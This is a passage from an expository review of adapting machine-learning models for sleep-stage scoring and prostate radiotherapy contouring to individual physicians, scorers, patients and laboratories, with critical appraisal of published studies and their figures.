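Adaptation assumes that a physician's style is consistent enough to learn and that following it does not harm patients. Radiotherapy researchers have tested both assumptions. In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied 373 men who had radiotherapy after surgeons removed a cancerous prostate. To plan this treatment, a physician outlines on a CT scan the area that may still contain cancer cells. No tumour is visible, so, much as in sleep scoring, there is no certain answer to check the outline against, and published guidelines leave room for judgement.

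The researchers first trained a network to look at a scan and its outline and name the physician responsible. It was right 87% of the time, whereas guessing among the four physicians would give about 25%. All four had used the same guideline, so their styles were consistent enough for a network to recognise. (Trainees usually drew the first outline, the responsible physician corrected it, and the other physicians reviewed it, so each style partly belonged to a team.)

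Before building a model that imitated these styles, the researchers compared patients' outcomes. Among 212 men with a median follow-up of 4.3 years, they found no significant difference between physicians in cancer recurrence or severe side effects. If one physician's patients had done better, the researchers would have proposed using that physician's outlines to improve the guidelines. Comparing outcomes first was sensible, but the evidence that they were equal is weak, because a study with about 53 patients per physician could easily have missed a real difference.

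The PSA-Net model has a shared part that analyses the scan and a separate output part for each physician. The shared part learns from every patient, while each physician's output part learns only from that physician's patients. This allows the model to imitate a physician who has few cases. Another output part learns from all the physicians' patients and draws a general outline.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which shows how much two areas overlap. Adapting to each physician raised it by an average of 3.4% over a general model, and adapting to another hospital, the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, raised it by 5%. The gain did not depend much on visible differences in style. The physicians' outlines looked clearly different only after the researchers added a training penalty for errors in shape or in overlap with nearby organs, and this penalty did not significantly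 improve accuracy.

In an earlier study by the same group, physicians slightly preferred their own outlines to the software's, but clearly preferred the software's outlines to other physicians'. Most of the edits they wanted were stylistic. This supports the claim that adaptation would reduce the number of corrections. It also suggests that physicians may accept a general model more readily than a colleague's "digital twin".

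Sleep software could copy the design by offering both a version adapted to the user and a general one. A physician could read the night's scoring in a familiar style, while the clinic could use the general version to compare its results with other clinics'. Phan and Mikkelsen do not propose an outcome check like the one in *PSA-Net*. Researchers could do such a check by comparing how well N3 totals from a strict scorer and a generous one predict patients' symptoms or response to treatment.

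### Keeping the minority votes

A consensus by majority vote discards the votes of the minority. If five scorers label an epoch N1, N1, N2, N2 and N2, the consensus is N2, exactly as if all five had chosen it. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, kept this information by training models on soft labels, which divide an epoch between several stages:

soft label = (1 − α) × majority label + α × shares of the vote

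α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the vote shares get. In the example, the majority label gives N2 a value of 1 and every other stage 0, while the vote shares are 0.6 for N2 and 0.4 for N1. With α = 0.5, the soft label for N2 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and for N1 it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The soft label changes which predictions training favours. With the majority label, the penalty is 0.01 for a model that gives N2 a probability of 0.99 and 0.22 for one that gives it 0.80, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty about an epoch on which two of the five experts disagreed. With the soft label, the penalty is the weighted sum −0.8 log p(N2) − 0.2 log p(N1). A prediction of 0.99 for N2 and 0.01 for N1 now has a penalty of 0.93, while a prediction of 0.80 and 0.20 has a penalty of 0.50.

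Fiorillo and colleagues trained two existing networks with and without soft labels. DeepSleepNet-Lite is a small network that reads a single EEG channel, and SimpleSleepNet reads all the available channels. The table lists each result with majority labels first, then with soft labels.

| Network and recordings | Accuracy | Calibration error | Similarity to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, healthy | 76.9% → 80.2% | 0.163 → 0.016 | 0.817 → 0.873 |
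| DeepSleepNet-Lite, sleep apnoea | 77.3% → 79.4% | 0.131 → 0.009 | 0.840 → 0.878 |
| SimpleSleepNet, healthy | 87.1% → 88.8% | 0.126 → 0.108 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| SimpleSleepNet, sleep apnoea | 85.3% → 86.8% | 0.145 → 0.125 | 0.889 → 0.906 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Similarity compares the model's five probabilities with how the scorers' votes were split, and 1 means the proportions are identical.

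DeepSleepNet-Lite improved most in calibration. On the healthy recordings, its confidence had averaged 93%, but it was right on only 77% of epochs. With soft labels, both figures were close to 80%. Softening the labels in any way brings some of this benefit. When the researchers ignored the minority votes and spread a little of the label evenly over all five stages, calibration error on the sleep apnoea recordings also fell to 0.009. But similarity to the vote rose only to 0.859, compared with 0.878 for soft labels.

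SimpleSleepNet was more accurate but barely less confident, with its predicted stage still having an average probability above 99%. Fiorillo and colleagues concluded that it overfits to the majority vote. Such a model would suit uncertainty-guided review poorly, because its confidence would rarely be low enough to flag an epoch for a clinician.

The largest gain in similarity reported in the abstract, 6.4%, comes from a third dataset, in which six clinicians scored sleep recordings from 70 women with sleep-disordered breathing. Two of the six had kappas of only 0.11 and 0.12 with the consensus, barely better than chance. An unusual scoring style could hardly explain so much disagreement from a trained clinician, so a fault in the data is more likely, such as labels misaligned with the recording. If so, part of the gain comes from a model learning to reproduce the effect of faulty labels.

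The Dreem results are more reliable, but the researchers tested the models against votes from the same five scorers who supplied the training labels. A test against other scorers' votes would show whether the benefit of soft labels extends beyond this panel.

### An ensemble trained on many people's scoring

In *SLEEPYLAND*, Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025) relied on the variety of scorers across a large collection of recordings, without using several scorers' labels for the same night. They trained three kinds of neural network on up to 27,494 nights from an American research archive. Some versions used EEG, some used eye movements and some used both. Their combined model, SOMNUS, averages the probabilities from all these versions and chooses the most probable sleep stage.

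SOMNUS was not trained on any Dreem recordings, but it matched the Dreem consensus better than any of the five scorers did. It also did better than SimpleSleepNet, which was trained on that consensus.

| Agreement with the Dreem consensus | Healthy: macro F1 | Healthy: kappa | Sleep apnoea: macro F1 | Sleep apnoea: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scorer | 78.6 | 0.80 | 72.7 | 0.77 |
| Best scorer | 80.8 | 0.83 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
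| SimpleSleepNet | 82.4 | 0.85 | 77.6 | 0.82 |
| SOMNUS | 85.2 | 0.89 | 80.2 | 0.85 |

SOMNUS is very good at predicting how a group of experts would vote, but this does not prove that it scores a patient's sleep more accurately than the best expert. Voting cancels out many individual habits, and so does averaging networks trained on many people's labels. A human scorer has only one style and is marked down wherever their choice differs from the majority's, even if that choice is defensible.

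Individual clinicians would still disagree with SOMNUS. Its kappa with the five scorers ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 on the healthy recordings and from 0.73 to 0.80 on the sleep apnoea recordings. The averages, 0.80 and 0.77, are the same as the average scorer's kappa with the consensus. SOMNUS therefore matches a single user about as closely as a vote of five experts would. That may be enough for a clinic that wants comparable results, but it will not satisfy a physician who wants the software to score as they do.

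A model's advantage over human scorers may also be smaller when the scorers apply the rules in similar ways, because the model then has fewer individual habits to average out. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* (2026), four scorers had kappas of 0.86 to 0.88 with their consensus on 27 recordings. The model had a kappa of 0.86, lower than three of the four. These scorers agreed far better about N1 than the Dreem scorers did. Their F1 scores for it were 0.74 to 0.79, while the Dreem scorers averaged 0.50 on the healthy recordings and 0.45 on the others.

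Dei Rossi and colleagues say that their training data includes many scorer styles, which reduces the influence of any one of them. This is plausible, because a model trained on both strict and generous scorers should score somewhere between them. But their comparisons do not isolate the effect of the scorers. A version trained on more datasets did better on five of seven outside datasets, but the added datasets also brought new patients and equipment. Training on many scorers also cannot remove a habit that most of them share.

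The paper recommends learning from clinicians' corrections but warns against overfitting to "scorer-specific biases". The SOMNUS networks could help to identify the epochs where such adaptation would do least harm. A simple statistical model that combined the networks' uncertainty with the disagreement between them predicted which epochs the Dreem scorers had disagreed on, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83.

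### Weighting scorers with a classifier

A majority vote gives a scorer the same weight on every sleep stage, although the same person may be consistent about Wake and erratic about N1. To improve the consensus, Hoseini and colleagues gave each scorer a separate weight for each stage.

They first trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, for each of the five scorers to predict that scorer's labels from 60 measurements of the EEG and chin muscle activity. For each scorer, they then made a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each of the scorer's labels (rows) occurred with each of the classifier's predictions (columns).

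Next, they divided each number by its column total, so that each column adds up to 1. A value of 0.30 in the N2 row and N1 column means that the scorer chose N2 for 30% of the epochs that the classifier labelled N1.

To label an epoch, they took each scorer's label, looked up the column for that stage in the scorer's own matrix, and added the five columns together:

score(M) = R₁(M, y₁) + R₂(M, y₂) + … + R₅(M, y₅)

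Here yⱼ is the label from scorer j, and Rⱼ(M, yⱼ) is the value in row M of the column for that label. The stage with the highest score becomes the new label.

This can change a majority vote for N1 into a label of N2, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose all five scorers have the same matrix. Its N1 column contains 0.20 for Wake, 0.50 for N1 and 0.30 for N2. Its N2 column contains 0.04 for N1, 0.90 for N2 and 0.06 for N3. If three scorers choose N1 and two choose N2, the score for N1 is 3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 = 1.58 and the score for N2 is 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.90 = 2.70, so the new label is N2.

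The matrix shows only how well a classifier imitates a scorer, because it contains no true stages. Its columns are the classifier's predictions and its rows are the scorer's labels, but Hoseini and colleagues use the scorer's label to choose a column and then treat the rows as the possible true stages. A low value for N1 could mean that the scorer is unreliable, or that the classifier cannot recognise N1 from its 60 measurements, which include nothing about eye movements or the epochs before and after.

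The researchers then tested the new labels by training classifiers to predict them. With a random forest, accuracy rose from 84.95% for the consensus labels supplied with the dataset to 86.07% for the new labels on the healthy recordings, and from 84.48% to 86.04% on the sleep apnoea recordings. Accuracy also improved with two other kinds of classifier, and with EEG measurements alone.

This shows that the new labels are easier to predict, but not that they are closer to the truth. If the researchers had labelled every epoch N2, a classifier could have reached 100%, but the labels would have been useless. Their method is much less extreme, but they used one classifier's successes and failures to choose the labels, then evaluated those labels by how well similar classifiers could predict them.

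The results for individual stages suggest that the method achieved some of its improvement by sacrificing performance on N1. With the random forest and both kinds of signal, the F1 score for N1 fell from 34.3 to 31.9 on the healthy recordings and from 14.1 to 6.5 on the sleep apnoea recordings. Across all 12 combinations of classifier, dataset and signals, N1 became harder to predict and N2 easier. One would expect this if the method relabelled doubtful N1 epochs as N2, the most common stage. The researchers have published the new labels, so others can count how many epochs changed from N1 to N2.

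Hoseini and colleagues argue that the gains with other classifiers show that the labels are not simply fitted to the random forest. But all three classifiers used the same measurements, so each will probably classify an epoch as N2 if its measurements resemble those of N2. The researchers acknowledge that their scorer profiles are "not direct clinical proof" that one scorer is right and another wrong, and say future work should test the method on people whose recordings the classifiers did not train on.

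A better test would be to build the new labels from four of the five scorers and check whether they match the fifth scorer's labels better than a plain majority vote of the same four does. Researchers could repeat this with each scorer left out in turn and look at N1 separately. The fifth scorer's labels would also reflect personal habits, but they would not depend on what a classifier can easily predict.

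## Adapting a model to one patient

Unlike adapting a model to a scorer, adapting it to a patient can help only if patients' signals differ from one another in ways that last from night to night.

### Differences that last

People's EEGs differ in consistent ways. According to *Genetics of rapid eye movement sleep in humans*, researchers reported in the 1930s that they could tell by eye which waking EEG recordings came from the same person. Later studies found that sleep EEGs also differ between people, and that the mix of frequencies in non-REM sleep stays largely the same even after sleep deprivation. *Individual Differences in Frequency and Topography of Slow and Fast Sleep Spindles* reports that the pattern of spindle-frequency activity across a person's scalp correlated at about 0.6 between two nights.

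These personal patterns are strong enough to mislead a classifier. Kyllönen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-like individual signatures dominate sleep EEG over insomnia-specific features*, recorded 198 people in Finland and the Netherlands for two nights each. They trained a classifier to tell from a single epoch whether the sleeper had no insomnia, mild insomnia or a more severe form. Its accuracy was about 98% when the training and test epochs came from the same people and nights, but only 57% to 66% when it was trained on the first night and tested on the second. On new people, accuracy was about 35%, no better than guessing among three categories. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the sleepers rather than their insomnia. The drop between nights also suggests that a single night does not fully capture a person's lasting patterns.

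Adaptation usually requires at least one night that someone has scored by hand, so it is of little use to a patient who comes in for a single PSG and more useful when many nights will follow. *Sleep Analysis Using Longitudinal Ear-EEG Recordings* (Banluesombatkul, Strøm et al., 2025) describes 576 nights from 24 people with chronic pain, who slept with EEG electrodes in their ears, mostly at home. Each person spent one of these nights in hospital with a full PSG, which a technician scored. The researchers did not adapt their model to individuals, but a clinic with similar data could use each person's scored night to improve the scoring of about 23 others.

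### An early demonstration

Mikkelsen and de Vos (2018), in *Personalizing deep learning models for automatic sleep staging*, tested this idea on a public database with two nights from each of 19 people and one night from a twentieth. They used one EEG channel and one eye-movement channel. They trained a general neural network on at least 29 of the nights, then trained it ten more times on one person's first night. They tested it on that person's second night, which was not in the training data. By varying the training nights, they produced 311 general networks to start from.

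The general models had an average accuracy of 82% to 84%, depending on the number of training nights. Fine-tuning added about two percentage points. Only a few people had large gains, typically those whom the general model had scored with less than 80% accuracy, and median accuracy fell for four people.

Mikkelsen and de Vos deliberately included the person's first night in the general model's training data, so that any gain would come from giving that night more weight and not from adding new data. Training on other people's data was still essential, because a network trained only on one person's first night did much worse.

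Mikkelsen and de Vos suggest that people with accuracy above 80% gained little because human scorers agree on only about 83% of epochs. Chance may also have exaggerated the contrast with difficult cases. The researchers identified these cases by the general model's accuracy on the same night they used to measure the gain, so for some of them that accuracy may have been low by chance.

### Keeping the adapted model close to the original

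A night provides roughly a thousand labelled epochs, while Mikkelsen and de Vos's network had more than 16 million adjustable values. A network of that size can easily fit the peculiarities of one night, such as a loose electrode or a scorer's mistakes. Developers normally limit overfitting by setting aside some labelled data and stopping training when accuracy on it begins to fall. Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Automatic Sleep Staging with Single-Night Data*, point out that this does not work here because epochs set aside from the same night are too similar to the rest.

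They started with SeqSleepNet, a network trained on 200 people from a Montreal archive, and adapted it separately to each of 75 healthy people from a larger version of the database that Mikkelsen and de Vos had used. As before, they fine-tuned on each person's first night and tested on the second. With ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on the second night began to fall after only five passes through the first night's data.

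Their remedy was to penalise the adapted model for departing from the original model's predictions. For one epoch, the quantity that training tries to minimise is:

loss = (1 − α) × [−log q(y)] + α × Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

Here y is the stage the scorer chose, and q(y) is the probability the adapted model gives to that stage. For each stage c, p(c) is the original model's probability and q(c) is the adapted model's. The sum runs over all five stages, and α is a number from 0 to 1. (The full formula averages over epochs and adds a small penalty for large network weights.)

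The first part is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the scorer. The sum in the second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities depart from the other's and is zero when they are identical.

When α is 0, the second part disappears and the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning. When α is 1, the scorer's labels have no influence and nothing in training pushes the model away from its original predictions. For values in between, the training target is a blend of the scorer's labels and the original model's probabilities.

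Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of epoch a probability of 0.70 for N2 and 0.30 for N3. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model would switch to N3 once the scorer had labelled more than half of these epochs N3. With α = 0.4, the target probability for N3 is 0.6 × the scorer's share of N3 labels + 0.4 × 0.30, which exceeds one half only when the scorer has labelled more than 63% of them N3. A consistent feature of the person's sleep can still change the scoring, but it needs stronger evidence.

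Average results on the second night were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% | 0.648 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0 | 77.4% | 0.677 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0.2 | 79.0% | 0.697 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0.4 | 79.6% | 0.706 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0.6 | 78.8% | 0.697 |
| Fine-tuned, α = 0.8 | 77.0% | 0.672 |

The best version gained 4.5 percentage points over the original model, about half of which ordinary fine-tuning also achieved. It did as well as a network trained from scratch on dozens of people from the same database, which reached 79.1%. The researchers picked 0.4 by looking at the test nights, which flatters the result slightly, but the neighbouring values did nearly as well. (Their discussion recommends a large α for strong personalisation. By their own formula, a large α makes personalisation weaker.)

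As in the earlier study, difficult cases gained most. Adaptation raised second-night accuracy by 9.0 points for people whom the original model had scored with less than 77% accuracy on the first night, and by 0.9 points for everyone else. The overall average implies that about 33 of the 75 people were in the first group. This comparison is more convincing than the earlier one because the researchers identified the difficult cases on one night and measured the gain on another. A clinic could therefore check the general model against the labelled night and adapt it only if it did badly.

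In *Personalization of automatic sleep scoring*, Lorenzen, Heremans and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with wearable EEG. Kappa improved by 15% for people who started below 0.70 and by about 2% for those who started above 0.80. The KL penalty made the results less variable while barely reducing the average gain. Models trained on large datasets also benefited, so the gain does not seem to depend on starting with a weak general model.

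### A new device or a new person

Part of the gain in Phan and colleagues' study may have been unrelated to the individual. SeqSleepNet had been trained on an EEG channel on the side of the head, while the new recordings used one between the forehead and the crown, so fine-tuning had to adapt the model to a new channel as well as a new person. The researchers note that the people who gained only 0.9 points had the same change of channel, which suggests the channel alone does not explain the larger gains. But the change may affect some people's signals more than others'.

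Researchers can measure adaptation to a device separately from adaptation to a patient by testing on people whose recordings were not used in fine-tuning. Lebiecka-Johansen, Strøm and colleagues did this with a version of U-Sleep in *Benefits of Different Strategies to Adapt Sleep Scoring Models from Scalp- to Ear-EEG* (2025). Fine-tuning on other people's ear recordings raised median kappa in three datasets, from 0.71 to 0.82, from 0.67 to 0.77 and from 0.57 to 0.64. None of this improvement can come from knowledge of the person tested. A study of personal adaptation should therefore start from a model that already suits the device. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a gain to the patient's own labelled night when anyone's night would have produced it.

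It can also be hard to tell whether a model has adapted to a device or to a scorer. Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, adapted a model to a chest patch that records heartbeat and movement. They tested it on each of 13 people after fine-tuning on the other 12, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.1%. A single scorer had labelled all 105 nights, using a separate EEG device, and had scored 35% of epochs as N3 (deep sleep). Before fine-tuning, the model found only about 40% of these N3 epochs. It may have needed to learn the chest patch's signals, or this scorer's tendency to score N3 liberally. The participants were also restricting their time in bed to treat insomnia, and this restriction can itself increase the share of deep sleep.

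Developers can also adapt a model to a group of similar patients, so that each new patient doesn't need a labelled night. In *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography* (2026), fine-tuning on one sex at a time raised kappa to 0.680 for men and 0.629 for women. The reported gains imply a starting kappa of 0.589 for both sexes, which is probably the figure for all patients together. If so, some of the men's apparent gain may be due to their recordings being easier to score.

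### Adapting without manual labels

The need for a hand-scored night is the main obstacle to adapting a model to one patient, so several groups have tried to adapt models without one. Lorenzen and colleagues tested two label-free methods and found no benefit from either.

Ahangarkiasari, Damgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised domain transfer*, took their idea from experienced scorers, who sometimes ignore a channel on a bad recording because using it would produce a nonsensical hypnogram. They trained a second network to distinguish U-Sleep's output on clean recordings from its output on distorted ones. They then adjusted U-Sleep so that its output on distorted recordings looked more like its output on clean ones. When noise replaced the EEG channel, average kappa rose from 0.23 to 0.42. (The abstract gives the largest gain as 0.29, but these averages differ by 0.19.) The 0.19 gain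 disappeared when the researchers repeated the standard signal processing after adding the noise, although gains with other distortions remained.

The method had no significant effect on a real set of 120 recordings from another study. The researchers think the set was too small, because good results required several thousand recordings. No single patient could supply that many. Making hypnograms look more typical could also be harmful when a patient's sleep really is unusual, as when someone with narcolepsy enters REM soon after falling asleep.

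In *StableSleep*, Arasu and Jahangiri (2025) adjust a small part of the network during the night to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The adjustment pauses when entropy is outside a set range, and the model returns to earlier settings if it drifts too far. They report consistent gains over the unadjusted model but don't give that model's results, and the adjusted model's kappa was only 0.394. Lower entropy makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right, so wrong labels could drop off the clinician's list in uncertainty-guided review.

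A more promising approach is to take labels from a better sensor. *Learning individual autonomic representations of sleep stages* (van der Aar, van Gilst and colleagues, 2025) studied 59 people with various sleep disorders, who wore a wrist pulse sensor and a wearable EEG at home for up to seven nights. Software scored the EEG, and the researchers used its labels to adapt the wrist sensor's model to each person, then compared the model with manual scoring of a clinical PSG, treating N1 and N2 as one stage. Performance improved for 82.5% of people, and the improvement became significant with three or more training nights. The patient has to wear the EEG for only a few nights, and nobody has to score the recordings.

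### When the labelled night is a poor guide

The night that a technologist scores is often the patient's first in a laboratory, and people tend to sleep worse in an unfamiliar place. Kyllönen and colleagues' participants slept 18 minutes less on the first night than on the second in one dataset and 22 minutes less in the other. A model fine-tuned on such a night may overestimate how often the patient is awake, and it has fewer examples of sleep to learn from. The sensor may also fail. Banluesombatkul and colleagues had manual labels only for the 24 hospital nights, and their quality check rejected the ear recordings from five of them. Fine-tuning on several nights would reduce both problems.

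A change in the patient's health is a more serious problem for home monitoring, because detecting it may be the reason for monitoring. If a patient's labelled night was recorded during an illness, or soon after they started a drug that alters the EEG, the model may learn the altered signals as their normal sleep. A model that keeps adjusting to recent nights could also learn a gradual change as normal. If slow waves weakened over several months, it might still report the usual amount of N3. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem when they tracked sleep during treatment, because their model never trained on the person it was scoring.

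The KL penalty limits such errors by keeping the adapted model close to the original, which was trained on many people. A clinic could also run both models and have a technologist score a new night when the two models' results begin to diverge or when the patient changes medication. Updating a model with routine corrections raises further problems, which also affect models shared by a whole laboratory.

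### Separating the patient from the scorer

If the same person scores the training night and the test night, fine-tuning can raise accuracy by teaching the model about that person's scoring habits, even if it learns nothing about the patient.

Mikkelsen and de Vos rejected this explanation. Six scorers had labelled their recordings, and nine of the 19 people had the same scorer on both nights. If the model had mainly learned scorers' habits, these nine should have gained most. Their gains did not stand out, and they included three of the four people whose accuracy fell. This is useful evidence, but the group is small, and its members may have had less room to improve. Van der Aar and colleagues' result also suggests that the model learned something about the patient, since their training labels came from software and their test labels from manual scoring.

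A second scorer would allow a direct test. Scorer A labels both nights for every patient, and scorer B, preferably from another centre, independently labels the second nights. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on the patient's own first night and another on a different patient's first night, using the same device and A's labels both times. They then compare both copies with A's and B's labels for the patient's second night. With invented figures, the gains in kappa over the original model might be:

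| Fine-tuned on A's labels for | Tested against scorer A | Tested against scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| A different patient | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The gain of 0.02 in the bottom right corner reflects the device and any scoring conventions that A and B share, because it involves neither the patient nor A's personal habits. Moving from the bottom row to the top adds 0.05, the benefit of knowing the patient. Moving from B's column to A's adds 0.03, the effect of learning A's style. In real results, the difference between the columns might be larger in the top row, which would suggest that the model had learned how A handles this patient's particular ambiguities. Researchers should repeat the comparison with nights from many patients, because one unusual night could distort the bottom row.

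Existing datasets are not well suited to this test. The Dreem recordings that Hoseini and colleagues used have five scorers but only one night per person. A database with two nights per person, such as the one Phan and colleagues used, would need new labels. If one scorer had already labelled both nights for all 75 people, another would have to score only each person's second night. At one and a half to two hours per night, that would take about 110 to 150 hours.

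## Adapting a model to one laboratory and retraining it on corrections

A sleep laboratory collects far more labelled nights than any one patient can provide, and it can use them to adapt a program. It can fine-tune the program once on past recordings to suit local conditions, or keep retraining it on the corrections that technologists make in routine work. Both methods train the program to match the laboratory's own labels, including any mistakes in them.

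### What differs between laboratories

Models usually do worse on recordings from somewhere new. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2021), in *Inter-database validation of a deep learning approach for automatic sleep scoring*, trained a separate neural network on each of six public databases. The networks averaged a kappa of 0.80 on new recordings from their own database and 0.54 on the other five databases, where individual pairings of network and database ranged from 0.39 to 0.75.

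They name several possible causes. Patients differ in health and physiology. Equipment differs in sampling rate, electrode position, amplification and noise. The hum from the power supply also differs, at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Scorers differ in training and in how they read the rules.

Such differences can stay hidden until someone tests a model elsewhere. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman added filters to remove electrical interference, hoping to make the databases more alike. On 25 recordings from Dublin, the kappa of the network trained there stayed at 0.79, but the average kappa of the networks trained elsewhere fell from 0.51 to 0.07. The researchers could not explain the drop.

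Part of the usual loss probably comes from the change of scorers. In the studies that Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman reviewed, kappa between human scorers at the same centre ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Between centres it was mostly lower, with a minimum of 0.46. They could not calculate how much of their networks' loss this explains, because none of the six databases had been scored by people from different centres.

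Fine-tuning on local labels corrects for all these differences at once, because training only compares the model's output with the scorer's label and has no information about why they differ. Suppose a model finds too little N3 at a new laboratory, either because the equipment there records slow waves as smaller than they are or because the local scorers are generous with N3. Fine-tuning makes much the same change in both cases, and the model labels more epochs N3. This makes the model more accurate if the equipment is the cause, but teaches it a local habit if the scorers are.

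Ganglberger and colleagues adapted an American model to home recordings from South Korea. The population and equipment were new to the model, there was one EEG channel instead of two, and the technologists who labelled the recordings all worked in one Boston laboratory. The original model's mean kappa with three of these technologists was 0.55 according to the abstract and 0.52 according to the text. Fine-tuning on 324 randomly chosen nights raised its agreement with them to the level of their agreement with one another, and using 324 difficult nights instead raised it further. The best version, which also learned from the three technologists' majority votes on other patients, reached 0.72 to 0.76, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 between the technologists. Fine-tuning clearly improved agreement, but these figures don't show how much the model learned about Korean sleepers, the single channel or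 the Boston laboratory's scoring.

To find out whether a model disagrees with local scorers because of their style or because of the signals, a laboratory could exchange recordings with another centre where the model does well. If the local scorers also disagree with the model on the other centre's recordings, the cause is probably their style. If the other centre's scorers disagree with the model on the local recordings, the cause is more likely to be the signals or the patients.

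### Better in Bern, worse elsewhere

Electrode placement has surprisingly little effect on U-Sleep's accuracy. Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *U-Sleep’s resilience to AASM guidelines*, found that a bug in the original code had caused the network to be trained on random combinations of electrodes instead of the recommended ones. They trained a new version with the recommended combinations and tested both versions on recordings from the university hospital in Bern. Both had a mean F1 score of 72.5.

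Local training made much more difference. The researchers fine-tuned the new version on three quarters of Bern's 8,884 recordings and trained another network from scratch on those recordings alone. They tested all the versions on held-out recordings from Bern and from the 13 public datasets that had supplied U-Sleep's original training data.

| Version of U-Sleep | F1 in Bern | Average F1 on public datasets |
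|---|---|---|
| Trained on public datasets | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Then fine-tuned on Bern | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| Trained only on Bern | 77.6 | 69.9 |

Fine-tuning improved performance by 4.8 points in Bern but reduced it by 6.3 points elsewhere. The bottom two rows are nearly the same, so the fine-tuned network did no better on the public datasets than one that had never trained on them, even though it had earlier trained on thousands of their recordings.

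This is the catastrophic forgetting that Phan and Mikkelsen warned about. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of adjustable values, called weights. Training on Bern recordings changes the weights to reduce errors in Bern, but the penalty doesn't measure how those changes affect scoring of recordings from elsewhere.

The 6.3-point difference somewhat overstates the loss of general ability, because the original version had been trained on the public datasets. It is fairer to compare the networks on centres that were new to them. The original scored 72.5 in Bern, and the network trained only on Bern scored 69.9 on the public datasets, although these scores come from different recordings. Training on Bern's varied patients had not prepared that network for other centres. Fiorillo and colleagues concluded that differences between centres matter more than variety within one.

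They had tried to limit forgetting with a low learning rate, so that each training step changed the weights only slightly. Developers can also freeze most of the network, as Ganglberger and colleagues did when they adjusted only its last two layers, or mix older recordings from other centres into the new training data. The penalty that Phan and colleagues used to keep a patient's model close to the original would also work for a laboratory's model.

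An adapted model may do worse than the one it replaced if the laboratory buys new amplifiers, starts treating children or joins a trial with other hospitals. A laboratory that scores only its own patients and expects none of these changes might not mind if the model does worse on patients from elsewhere.

The benefit of local training also depends on what the model has already learned. In *CAISR* (Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2025), a program that scores sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements improved by 2% to 5% after fine-tuning on 49 recordings from one Boston laboratory. The researchers ask whether matching a laboratory's own scoring is always the best practice.

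### Finding out why agreement is poor

Poor agreement with local scorers can have several causes, and fine-tuning is the right remedy for only some of them. *Fully-automated sleep staging*, the 2026 validation of U-Sleep in Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder, shows how a laboratory can investigate the cause. These patients are hard to score because their waking EEG may be slow, the spindles that mark N2 may be missing, and there may be few eye movements in REM. Experts have proposed modified rules for such cases, which may make scoring more consistent within a centre but less consistent between centres.

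U-Sleep's mean kappa was 0.82 on public recordings but only 0.66 on 339 recordings from two research centres, one in Denmark and one in Germany. Fine-tuning on both centres together raised the lower figure to 0.74, and fine-tuning for each centre separately raised it to 0.75. At a third centre, which had supplied no training data, the version fine-tuned on both research centres raised the median kappa from 0.64 to 0.69. Further fine-tuning on that centre's own recordings raised it to 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on similar patients, and adapting to the particular laboratory added almost nothing.

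Agreement was still poor on some nights, so the researchers asked a second person to score 31 recordings without seeing the first scorer's labels or the model's. They had chosen 21 because kappa between the model and the first scorer was below 0.6, and the other ten from recordings with higher kappa. The table shows what results different causes of the poor agreement would produce and what the researchers found.

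| | First scorer and model | First and second scorer | Second scorer and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes plain errors | Low | High | Low |
| Model has learned the first scorer's habits | High | Low | Low |
| First scorer was careless or unusual | Low | Low | High |
| Recordings are ambiguous | Low | Low | Low |
| Mean kappa found | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The two scorers agreed with each other slightly less than with the model. If the model had simply failed, they would have agreed with each other much better than with it. The first scorer was closer to the second scorer than to the model on only eight of the 31 recordings. More training on the first scorer's labels might have raised the first kappa, but the second scorer would have had no reason to find the results more accurate.

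The way the researchers chose the recordings affects these figures. Some nights will have fallen below 0.6 partly by chance, for example because the first scorer was tired, and agreement on such nights tends to be higher when someone new scores them. On two recordings, the kappas between the first scorer and the model were 0.26 and 0.32, and they rose to about 0.50 and 0.55 with the second scorer. The researchers warn that such a small, selected sample cannot show how well scorers agree in general.

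The averages also hide some real errors. On the 21 difficult recordings, the two scorers gave the same label to 66% of epochs, and the model's kappa with these shared labels was 0.69. If chance agreement was around 30%, the model contradicted both scorers on roughly 14% of all epochs in these recordings. A laboratory looking for faults in its software should start with epochs like these.

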